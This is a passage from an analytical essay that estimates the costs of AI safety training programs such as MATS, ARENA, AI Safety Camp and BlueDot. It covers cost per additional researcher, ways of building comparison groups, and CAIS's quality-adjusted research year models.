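### Rebuilding the full cost of a MATS cohort

The $35,000 that MATS quoted for winter 2023–24 excludes staff time, so it understates the full cost. The full cost can't be calculated from MATS's own accounts either. According to Siviq, a website that presents nonprofits' tax filings, MATS received $6.3 million in 2024 and spent $2.9 million. Dividing its income by the number of scholars would therefore give more than twice what it spent on each. Using its spending instead would understate the cost, because AI Safety Support was paying the stipends and MATS's spending included no grants to individuals.

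Grants are a better starting point, and the winter 2024–25 cohort is the most recent one with grants of its own. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The cohort had 80 scholars, the number MATS expected to accept.
- Half of the money that Open Philanthropy awarded to MATS and AI Safety Support for two cohorts in 2024 went to this one.
- That money did not also pay for extensions.
- The program spent all of the grants.
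- No other donor contributed.

| Grant | Amount | Per scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the $5,763,638 for two cohorts | $2,881,819 | $36,023 |
| Research expenses | $660,000 | $8,250 |
| **Main program** | **$3,541,819** | **$44,273** |
| Project extensions | $2,321,550 | $29,019 |
| **Main program and extensions** | **$5,863,369** | **$73,292** |

The main program therefore cost about $44,000 a scholar, a quarter more than the $35,000 figure. Staff pay could account for most of the gap. MATS spent $1,284,514 on staff in 2024, and half of that, shared among 80 scholars, is about $8,000 each. Adding this to $35,000 gives $43,000. The close match is partly luck, since the $35,000 figure is for an earlier cohort and some staff worked on extensions.

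The second assumption affects the estimate most. The main program cost about $37,000 per scholar if this cohort received 40% of the shared money, and about $51,000 if it received 60%. Money from other donors could raise these figures. MATS lists $584,000 from Founders Pledge, which arrived ten days before the cohort began and would add $7,300 per scholar if MATS spent all of it on this cohort.

The cost per scholar should include the extension if a donor wants to know the price of everything MATS does with a typical scholar, but not if the donor wants the price of a ten-week fellowship. Including it brings the figure to more than double $35,000. The extension money did not go equally to all 80 scholars, because some stopped after ten weeks. MATS reported that 75 of 98 people in the summer 2025 cohort continued. If the same share continued in winter, each extension cost about $38,000.

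MATS's two-year general support grant of about $23.6 million provides a rough check on the two totals in the table. Kidd described a program with 100 fellows twice a year. Over four such cohorts, the grant would come to about $59,000 a fellow, which is between the two totals. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so either the same grant has to cover more fellows or other donors have to pay for the additional ones.

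### Why the prices differ

Much of the variation in cost per participant comes from program length. AI Safety Camp and SPAR last about as long as MATS, but their participants work part time from home. Among the full-time programs, ARENA's grant comes to about $1,900 per participant per week, and MATS's 2024–25 program to about $4,400. Anthropic's stipend and computing come to about $7,400 per participant per week, excluding any staff or office costs.

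Stipends are the next largest difference. Anthropic's weekly rate is 2.4 times the $1,600 a week that MATS will pay in winter 2027, though MATS also provides housing and Anthropic does not list any. MATS's total stipend rose from $12,000 for winter 2024–25 to $15,000 for summer 2026 and $19,200 for winter 2027. That is a 60% increase overall, but the weekly rate rose by only a third because the program also grew from 10 weeks to 12.

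Housing, meals and travel also cost a good deal. Fellows in MATS's summer 2026 cohort received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. If Kidd's $40,800 was based on those terms, $13,800 remains for everything else, or $1,150 a week. A remote program avoids nearly all of that remaining cost. Costs also vary by city. Anthropic pays its London fellows £2,310 a week, about a fifth less than its American fellows at the exchange rate in ARENA's 2024 grant.

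Computing is now the fastest-growing cost at MATS. The summer 2026 budget works out at $4,000 a month. MATS offered $8,000 a month for autumn 2026, and the limit for technical fellows in winter 2027 is $16,000 a month, or $48,000 for the program. That $48,000 is more than the $40,800 Kidd quoted for an entire additional fellow. If the other $13,800 stays the same, a winter 2027 fellow who uses $12,000 of computing costs about $45,000, and one who uses the full allowance costs $81,000. The difference in cost between two fellows in the same cohort could therefore exceed the price of several places at ARENA.

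Staff numbers vary just as widely. When MATS quoted the $35,000 figure, it had eight full-time staff for 60 scholars. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition had three organisers for perhaps 160 people, and Kairos has twelve staff for more than 500 mentees in a round. The extra staff at MATS include research managers. In Rocket and colleagues' survey, the median scholar valued a research manager's help at $1,000 and the median mentor valued it at $3,000. With about three scholars to each mentor, the combined value is roughly $2,000 per scholar. A research manager on $100,000 a year earns about $19,000 in ten weeks, so by this measure they need to support about ten scholars to be worth the salary. Medians are a crude guide, since a few people may have gained far more than the rest.

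### When a low price moves the cost to participants

ARENA pays no stipend, so a software engineer on £60,000 a year who takes five weeks of unpaid leave gives up about £5,800. Together with the £7,450 from the grant, that place costs about £13,200, and the participant bears over two-fifths of it. A student on holiday may give up very little, so the total cost of a place can vary widely even when the grant pays the same amount. The people who can least afford to lose five weeks' pay are the most likely to stay away.

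Part-time programs take up participants' time, even though they seldom require anyone to leave a job. A SPAR mentee who works ten hours a week for three months puts in about 130 hours. At $30 an hour, the rate MATS paid in 2023–24, that time is worth $3,900, more than twice the estimate for Kairos's salaries. A mentee who would otherwise have studied the same subject alone gives up less.

MATS's stipend cut shifted costs in the same way. Scholars who would have come at either rate each received $4,000 less, and MATS used the money to fund places for people who would otherwise not have had one. That may well have been a good use of it, especially as MATS found in a later survey that 30% of alumni would have attended without a stipend. But attending cost the scholars who received less as much as before, and they paid more of it themselves.

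Other low prices are real savings. Remote participants already have somewhere to live, so nobody has to pay for a second home in Berkeley. Teaching nine people in one discussion also takes less of an expert's time than meeting each of them alone, although each person gets less attention.

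## What one additional researcher costs

An additional researcher is someone who does AI safety research because of a program and would not otherwise have done so. The cost of one is:

**cost per participant ÷ (share who become researchers with the program − share who would have become researchers anyway)**

The placement rate is the share of a program's participants who go on to work in AI safety, which the program can find by looking up its alumni. People can only estimate the share who would have done so without the program. The conversion rate is the placement rate minus that share.

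A hypothetical program with 100 participants at $35,000 each costs $3.5 million. If 80 participants become researchers and 40 of them would have done so without it, the program has added 40 researchers at $87,500 each. If 70 of the 80 would have done so without it, the program has added 10 researchers at $350,000 each.

| Would have become researchers anyway | Conversion rate | Cost per additional researcher |
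|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $43,750 |
| 20% | 60% | $58,333 |
| 40% | 40% | $87,500 |
| 60% | 20% | $175,000 |
| 70% | 10% | $350,000 |
| 75% | 5% | $700,000 |

The estimate becomes less reliable as the two shares get closer. If the true counterfactual share is 45% instead of 40%, the cost rises from $87,500 to $100,000. If it is 75% instead of 70%, the cost doubles. This problem is worst for selective programs because they choose people who were already likely to enter the field. Errors in the cost per participant matter much less. Replacing $35,000 with the $44,000 estimated earlier for MATS's main program raises every figure in the table by about a quarter.

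### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced. Sam Holton led the investigation and wrote it up with Misha Yagudin, one of Arb's two directors. Holton and Yagudin disclose that both directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The directors and the camp's organisers had the chance to comment on the draft.

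Arb surveyed participants from every edition of the camp, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading.

People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so Arb also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which were all online. It found 21 who had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it, not counting the camp project or its follow-ups. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight of the 101 (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

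Holton and Yagudin estimated a conversion rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. They applied it to the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 a year and an assumed 100 participants. The last row of this table adds the lowest rate in their study, 1.6%.

| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

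Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher leaves out the lowest and highest of its four estimates, because it pairs the smaller budget with the lower conversion rate and the larger budget with the higher one. That makes sense if better-funded camps convert participants at a higher rate, but Arb did not test this.

The 1.6% comes from dividing the four people who called the camp pivotal by all 249 participants, which assumes the camp converted none of those who did not reply. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but 1.6% is a lower bound only if those four are right about what they would have done without the camp.

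The camp's later spending fits the headline range fairly well. The tenth edition cost about $1,200 per participant. That is $12,000 per additional researcher at a 10% conversion rate, $24,000 at 5% and $75,000 at 1.6%, so the conversion rate is a bigger concern than the budget.

Even if Arb judged all eight people correctly, eight out of 101 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The rate also comes from earlier, much smaller camps. The fourth edition had 32 participants apart from its research leads, and the ninth had 130. If Habryka is right that quality fell after 2021, the old rate may be too high for the newer editions.

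Arb's test for a new researcher was also imprecise. It could count someone who published once on AI but had no career in AI safety, and miss someone who builds safety tools at a company but never publishes. The people Arb counted had chosen to apply to an AI safety program, and Holton and Yagudin concede that some of them may not have needed the camp to enter the field.

The assessment still shows how much placement and conversion can differ. Of the 101 people Arb looked up, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety at some point, six times as many as the eight it credited to the camp. A program that reported only the larger number would appear to spend one-sixth as much per researcher.

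### The comparison with upskilling grants

To judge whether the camp was good value, Holton and Yagudin compared it with LTFF's upskilling grants, which paid people at an average rate of $53,000 a year. They argued that even if every such grant produced an additional researcher, the camp's cost per additional researcher would be similar or lower.

The two numbers measure different things. The $53,000 is the price of a year of someone's time, and a grant may be shorter. Four months at that rate costs about $17,700, near the lower end of the camp's headline range. However, assuming that every grant succeeds is very generous. If only one six-month grant in four produces an additional researcher, each researcher costs $106,000.

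An upskilling grant also covers the living costs of someone studying full time, while the camp is part time and pays most participants little or nothing. Someone who moves into safety work after the camp may still need such a grant before anyone will hire them. In a comment on the assessment, one alumnus described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project and related study, attending MATS, and then doing independent research for about a year. If everyone who moves into safety work because of the camp needs a further year of upskilling at $53,000, the headline range rises to $65,000 to $83,000.

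Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp tends to reach people at an earlier stage, and that programs at different stages complement each other. A fairer comparison would follow people with similar experience who received either a camp place or a grant, and estimate how many in each group would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot Impact now offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, so evaluators could make this comparison with current recipients.

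### Placement figures from other programs

In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS told applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. A version it circulated on an academic mailing list limits that figure to alumni who finished before 2025, which matters because more recent fellows have had less time to find jobs.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, was answered by 123 MATS alumni. A table covering 106 of them implies that about 95% work at an AI safety organisation, though the written summary gives a range of 50–80% or more. The table also shows about 81% at a frontier AI company, so the two categories must overlap. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound.

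None of these figures is a conversion rate. MATS's closest evidence on what scholars would have done without the program comes from its winter 2023–24 cohort, 37% of whom expected that they would otherwise have spent that winter on alignment research. If the same share would have ended up in the field anyway, then at 80% placement and $44,000 a person, each additional researcher cost about $102,000. But scholars who would have spent the winter in a job or at university might have entered the field a year or two later. If including them raises the share to 60%, the cost is $220,000.

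According to *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact offered 342 people places on the course at a cost of about £440 each, or £150,000 in total. It judged from their applications that 18, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full time, which BlueDot gives as 37%, though it is just under 36%.

The increase of 105 is a before-and-after comparison. Dividing the total cost by 105 gives about £1,400 a person, but this assumes the course caused every career change in two years. The field was growing fast at the time, and 85 of the 105 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot claims only to have sped up those people's move into the field.

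The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot compared their earlier plans with what they had done since, read their answers to an alumni survey, and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course. If that is true of all 20, the conversion rate is about 6% and each additional researcher cost £7,500, compared with £10,000 if it is true of 15.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Some of the 85 might not have carried out their plans without the course. Some of the 20 may have entered the field anyway, because public interest in AI rose sharply in the year after they applied. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that its organisers would never know what participants would have done without it, because people take courses on subjects that already interest them.

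Soon after its fourth run ended, ARENA reported that four of the 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety roles, 24 more were actively looking for one, and two had decided against the field. ARENA's grant of £245,895 comes to about £61,500 for each of the four, or about £8,800 per person if all 24 job-seekers also found roles. Neither figure excludes people who would have found such a job anyway, and anyone hired within weeks of a five-week course may have been talking to the employer before it began.

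| Program | Placement or similar | Cost per person counted | Judged to be additional | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, fourth to sixth editions | 48 of 101 had published on AI | $2,500 | 8 of 101 | $15,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 | 123 of 342 in safety work | £1,200 | 20 of 342 | £7,500 |
| ARENA, fourth run | 4 of 33 in safety roles | £61,500 | No estimate | Unknown |
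| MATS, before 2025 | About 80% in safety work | $55,000 | No estimate | Unknown |

The AI Safety Camp row uses the tenth edition's cost, and the MATS row uses the estimated cost of its main program in winter 2024–25. The rows are not a ranking of the programs, because ARENA counted jobs within weeks and BlueDot counted them after two years.

High placement rates are common among fellowships. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. He called the result directional, and later said he had judged by eye what counted as working in the field. More than 10% of the fellows had gone on to another fellowship, so calculating the cost per researcher for the whole field would require adding up what every program spent on each person.

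### Following applicants who just missed a place

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked the published evidence from 17 programs, including all four in the table. None had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. AI Safety Camp was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

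Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never shared those investigations. Outsiders therefore cannot check any comparison group they may have used.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants a program barely accepted with those it barely rejected. If the two groups are about equally able and motivated, a later difference between them is probably due to the program. In the full version, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers use every applicant's score to predict how outcomes change as scores rise, then look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off.

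A program could do this with records it already has. It would first choose the outcome to measure, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision. It would then use applicants' scores to identify people on both sides of the cut-off and look up their jobs. Ideally, the person looking up the jobs would not know who got in. Applicants gave their details for a different purpose, so the program might need their consent.

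MATS has enough applicants to try this design. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted 63 more people (MATS, 2026). In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. The order of applicants near the cut-off is therefore partly luck, which is the situation where the design works best.

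In an example with invented numbers, 45 of the 60 lowest-ranked people with offers (75%) work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 38 of the 63 people on the waiting list (60%). The conversion rate is the difference, 15%, so at $35,000 a place each additional researcher costs about $233,000.

With so few people, though, the 95% margin of error on that 15% is about 16 percentage points. The true cost could be as low as $112,000, or the program could have had no effect. Combining four such cohorts would halve the margin and narrow the range to about $150,000 to $510,000. To get that many participants, small programs would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

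The comparison also has problems that more data would not fix:

- Rejected applicants try again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If many of those on the waiting list attend a later cohort, the two groups will end up looking alike even if the program works.
- They also go to other programs. A comparison with people who went to LASR Labs or Pivotal shows what MATS adds to those programs, which may be what a donor to MATS wants to know. It does not show what training as a whole achieves.
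- Rejection may put people off. Yale EA, a student group that runs an introductory fellowship on effective altruism, thought its rejected applicants might be less willing to get involved afterwards. Rejection would then make the program look more effective than it is.
- The result applies only to people near the cut-off. Someone who had rated applicants for ML4Good objected that it runs its bootcamps mostly for the best three or so participants, who would never be in the comparison. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help.

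A result for applicants near the cut-off is the right one for a donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places, because those places would go to similar applicants.

No AI safety program appears to have published such a study. Thomas-Walters's post prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had used in a funding application. The assessment gives a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Outside AI safety, researchers have used similar designs to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism is a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which used surveys to compare how conference attendees and non-attendees changed.

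Future Academy, a careers program in effective altruism, tried to assess a control group. The program cost $229,726, or about $11,000 per fellow, and its organisers estimated the cost at about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". That unit is a score for how much a person's career prospects improved, multiplied by the share of the improvement due to the program. One fellow can score more than one point, so $10,000 is not the cost of adding one person to the field. The organisers worried that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

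### Drawing lots for the last places

A lottery removes doubt about whether the two groups were alike to begin with. A program with 120 places could give 100 to its highest-ranked applicants and fill the other 20 by lottery from the next 40 applicants. The 20 who miss out become the comparison group. If the ranking among those 40 is mostly luck, the program loses little by ignoring it.

A study needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%. With 20 people per group in each cohort, that would take seven or eight cohorts, or about two and a half years at MATS's present rate. The researchers would then have to wait another 18 months to see where the last cohort ended up.

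In a comment on Thomas-Walters's post, Kidd argued against random admission at MATS. He thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, so a weaker cohort now could do lasting harm. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he expects the best mentors to refuse fellows they didn't choose. He also doubts that the results would be worth waiting for, since fellows who found an organisation or lead a research team typically do so 6–18 months after the program.

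His objection is strongest against randomising a whole cohort. In a lottery for only the last few places, each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take, and one would be chosen at random. None of his points count against looking up the people MATS has already rejected, because that would not change any admissions.

Others in the discussion thought it unfair that a strong applicant might lose a place by chance. One suggested telling applicants about the lottery in advance and giving those who lose it a certificate showing they had been good enough. Some applicants already lose places by chance, without being told, when two people of equal merit fall on either side of a cut-off.

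### Counting time saved

More broadly, Kidd argues that conversion is the wrong measure for MATS, whose main aim is to get people into AI safety careers sooner. The formula gives MATS no credit for a fellow who would otherwise have entered the field two years later.

Cost can also be measured per extra year of research. Suppose a program trains ten fellows at $44,000 each, or $440,000 in total. Without the program, one would never have entered the field, five would have entered a year later, and the other four would have done the same work anyway. The program has therefore added one researcher for $440,000. If that researcher works for ten years, the program has added 15 years of research, including the five from early entrants, at about $29,000 a year.

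The two kinds of benefit also depend on how long the work remains useful. If only the next three years matter, the new researcher contributes three years and the other five still contribute one each. The program has added eight years at $55,000 each, and five of them come from acceleration. This is why people who expect powerful AI soon tend to care more about acceleration.

The evidence on acceleration is thin so far. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, which fewer than half answered, 10% said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Publishing a paper sooner doesn't necessarily mean starting a career sooner. BlueDot says it accelerated 85 people but doesn't say by how much. If it was six months each, the course gained 42.5 years of work for its £150,000, or about £3,500 per year of work, before counting the 20 new entrants.

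To estimate how much sooner a program gets people into the field, comparing accepted applicants with those narrowly rejected could work better than a survey. The follow-up has to record when each person starts their first job in the field. If 80% of both groups had started by year three, but the accepted applicants had started a year earlier on average, a single count at that point would show no effect.

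### Whether someone else would have taken the job

Even a perfect lottery would not show whether a fellow got a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. In that case, the fellow gains but the employer does not. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything about this.

The cost of each additional researcher can rise a great deal if fellows displace other candidates. With the invented figures above, 15 of every 100 fellows entered the field because of the program, at $233,000 each. If equally good people would have filled half of those jobs and instead leave the field, the program has added only 7.5 researchers per 100 fellows, at $467,000 each. If those people find other safety jobs, the cost remains $233,000.

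MATS alumni's responses to a 2025 survey make this a real concern. In the survey, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé or reference may only help one candidate get hired over another, though it can also help an employer find a good candidate faster.

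Employers could supply most of the missing evidence. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

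## Measuring benefit in quality-adjusted research years

A count of additional researchers gives a professor who starts a safety laboratory next year the same weight as an engineer who starts a minor project in ten years. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had run ML Safety Scholars, published models intended to account for such differences. They measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the models to four programs for students. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies them to a prize and two conference events for people who already work in machine learning.

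### What one QARY is

One quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of full-time research, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, under a set of reference conditions. The researcher is a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning research community, working at peak productivity. They do the work now and stay in AI. Their topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. A year of research under other conditions counts for more or less than one QARY.

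For each participant, the modellers multiply seven factors at every point in a career and add up the products over the 60 years after the program starts:

**QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

| Factor | A value of 1 means | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2,000 hours of research a year | 0 before a student starts research |
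| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The average machine-learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 in the student programs |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 0 for topics with little bearing on safety, 10 or 100 for some others |
| Productivity | The person's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two |
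| Chance of staying in AI | Certain to stay | Lower later in a career |

Scientist-equivalence, ability and relevance are exchange rates. A scientist-equivalence of 10 for professors means that CAIS would give up ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of a professor's, if the two were otherwise alike. The modellers hold scientist-equivalence and ability constant over a career, so both can come outside the integral.

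A program's benefit is the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce with the program minus those they would have produced without it. Dividing the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

### The simplest case

The modellers begin with an imaginary program that costs $200,000 and has ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, whether or not the program runs. Those who do start research in two years and continue until year 60, for 58 years of work. The program changes only their topic, from something CAIS gives a relevance of 0 to adversarial robustness. All the other factors stay at 1.

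Each student therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and none without it. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs, and dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

In the terms of the previous section, this program adds a fifth of a safety researcher for $200,000, or one for every $1 million. The 58 QARYs are that one person's 58 years of work. A QARY calculation goes further than the cost of an additional researcher only once the other factors move away from 1, and they can move the answer a long way:

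| Change to the example | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 58 |
| Half the students would have worked on robustness anyway | 5.8 | 29 |
| The topic is ten times as relevant | 116 | 580 |
| Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay | 0.57 | 2.9 |

### Undergraduate stipends, stage by stage

The modellers add the real assumptions in stages. One of their programs, the ML Safety Student Scholarship, gave stipends to undergraduates who had a chance to do safety research with someone. Its budget was $50,000, including about $1,900 in fixed costs.

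In the first stage, the modellers use the program's own budget and number of students but keep 1.16 QARYs per student. The total is 28 QARYs, or 560 per $1 million, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,100 each.

The second stage replaces the flat 2% chance with a series of steps, each with its own probability. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, for example by getting a research internship, then perhaps enter a leading PhD program, and then find a post at a well-known research institution. The modellers multiply these probabilities and weight each possible job by its scientist-equivalence. They value a PhD student at 0.1 of a scientist during the degree but about 0.67 afterwards, because some become scientists and a few become professors. If 5% of graduates became professors and 17% became scientists, the professors would account for 0.50 of the 0.67. This stage raises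 the benefit of the stipends from 28 QARYs to 130.

The third step adjusts for ability and relevance, and raises the benefit again, from 130 QARYs to 900. The students' average ability is about 1, so nearly all of the change comes from relevance. The modellers expect the stipends to move students towards topics that CAIS rates well above adversarial robustness, although they allow for some drifting away after a PhD.

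The last stage brings in productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the time discount. It cuts the 900 QARYs to 17.

| QARYs per $1M after each stage | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career prospects and type of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
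| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The last stage divides the stipends' result by about 53, more than the other two adjustments combined. Most of this reduction comes from the time discount, which alone divides the result in the simple example by 20. But the last stage has little effect on the order of the programs, since it also divides MLSS's result by about 53 and Atlas's by about 72. It divides the student group's result by only 20, because some members are already PhD students and will produce research soon.

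The gap between Atlas and the stipends is mostly due to price. They differ by a factor of 37 in the first row, before the modellers make any assumptions about participants' careers, and by a factor of 72 in the last.

### The student programs compared

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for selected high-school students, with a scholarship and some teaching on AI safety. ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a summer course for undergraduates that CAIS had already discontinued. The student group is a composite of expensive, intensive groups at leading universities such as Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

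The numbers of participants below are not in the published results. They come from dividing each program's first-stage benefit by 1.16 QARYs.

| Program | Cost | Implied participants | Cost per participant | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 112 | $80,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 55 | $6,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 155 | $2,300 | 50 | 140 |
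| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 24 | $2,100 | 17 | 340 |

Atlas ranks last by a wide margin in QARYs per $1 million, but it produces more per participant than MLSS, about 0.38 QARYs compared with 0.12. If Atlas had cost $6,000 per participant instead of $80,000, it would have produced about 64 QARYs per $1 million, more than three times as many as MLSS.

MLSS did badly because the modellers thought it changed the topics of participants' later research relatively little. They expected its successor, an introductory course in machine-learning safety, to be better value. CAIS deserves credit for ranking its own course third of four, though it also ran the stipend program that came first.

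The student group's 155 people include only the newcomers in a given year. The modellers estimate that about three times as many students would participate meaningfully, so dividing the group's budget by all participants would give a much lower cost per person for the same program.

### Paying a researcher directly

For comparison, the modellers imagine two grants for studying trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model and can later trigger. One grant pays a research scientist $500,000 for a year, and the other pays a PhD student $250,000 over five years.

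| Grant | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, the stipends are twice as good as the scientist, the student group is slightly worse, and MLSS and Atlas are worse than either grant.

A reader asked how one year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 years of research. The modellers replied that they had in mind a scientist ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher. Research on trojans has a relevance of 10, and the scientist would otherwise have worked on something with a relevance of 0, so the year is worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs before discounting. At a 20% annual discount, work spread evenly over the coming year is worth a little under 0.9 times as much as work done today, which reduces the total to about 90. Most of the remaining drop to 84 comes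 from the scientist being slightly below peak productivity.

The calculation for the PhD student starts from the same 100, but the student counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as they will be later. Over five years, with a rough average discount of 0.5, that comes to 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5. The modellers said correcting the rounding would bring this to 8.4, close to the published 8.7.

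The tenfold ability makes a large difference to the comparison. The student programs get no such bonus, since their participants' average ability runs from about 0.9 for MLSS to 1.5 for the PhD students in the student group. With a scientist and a PhD student of average ability, both grants lose nine-tenths of their value:

| QARYs per $1M | As published | Average ability | Published ability, relevance of 100 |
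|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Student group | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| MLSS | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Atlas | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Scientist | 170 | 17 | 1,700 |
| PhD student | 35 | 3.5 | 350 |

In the middle column, MLSS moves slightly ahead of the scientist, and even Atlas is better than the PhD student. The stipends are 20 times as good as the scientist, up from twice as good.

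Giving the scientist some advantage is fair, because a funder can read an established scientist's papers before making a grant and can't do that with an undergraduate. The modellers write that ability may look hugely unequal after the fact, when people have publication records, but that they would be much less confident about it in advance. It is less clear that a funder can reliably find someone ten times better than average who would otherwise waste the year.

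Other assumptions make the grants look worse. The modellers count the grants' benefits only until the funding ends, but they credit the student programs with changes that last for decades. The grants also fund work on trojans, which is not the topic that CAIS rates highest. If the same two people work on a topic with a relevance of 100, as in the last column, funding the scientist is five times as good as funding the stipends. The published comparison therefore depends at least as much on who receives the research grant and what they work on as on anything about training.

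### How fast research loses value

With the 20% discount, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate entering their third year would finish a PhD. The table shows how many QARYs a full-time scientist of average ability would produce by year 60 if they always worked on adversarial robustness, stayed in AI and remained at peak productivity.

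| Annual discount | Starts now | Starts in 2 years | Starts in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

At a 20% annual discount rate, a career that starts today is worth only 4.5 years of present research. Its value depends heavily on when it starts and very little on whether it lasts 20 years or 40.

The modellers justify the figure by how research topics grow. Early work on a neglected topic attracts more people to it, and those who arrive first have the most influence over its direction. They think mechanistic interpretability might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They also consider 30% plausible, and point out that anyone who expects powerful AI soon should use a higher rate.

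A later estimate, from September 2025, put growth in technical safety staff at about 21% a year, very close to the assumed rate. But the field could have grown that fast for reasons unrelated to when its first papers appeared, such as public alarm about AI, so the match does not show that the discount is right.

Someone could also argue for a negative discount, on the grounds that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. A person who thought next year's research was worth 20% more than this year's would trade a year of research now for less than a quarter of a year of research eight years from now. The modellers accept that more advanced models will make some safety research more relevant, but they reply that language models in 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, and that benchmarks and tests should carry over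 to later systems even if the technology changes.

Changing the rate mostly doesn't affect the ranking of the four student programs, because their participants would start research at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates because of its PhD students, and joint last at very low rates.

The comparison with the scientist is less secure. At 30%, the scientist's year falls only from 84 QARYs to about 79, or 158 per $1 million. The stipends would fall from 340 to about 160 if all the students began research in two years, and to about 70 if they all began in eight. These rough conversions from the table above ignore changes in productivity over a career. Even so, a rate the modellers call plausible seems enough to eliminate the stipends' advantage over the scientist.

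### Programs for professionals

Two of the three professional programs score far higher than any student program, and the third scores slightly higher than the undergraduate stipends. All three took place at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. They were the Trojan Detection Challenge, which offered prizes, a social for people interested in safety, and a workshop with talks and paper awards. The modellers also tested two hypothetical variations.

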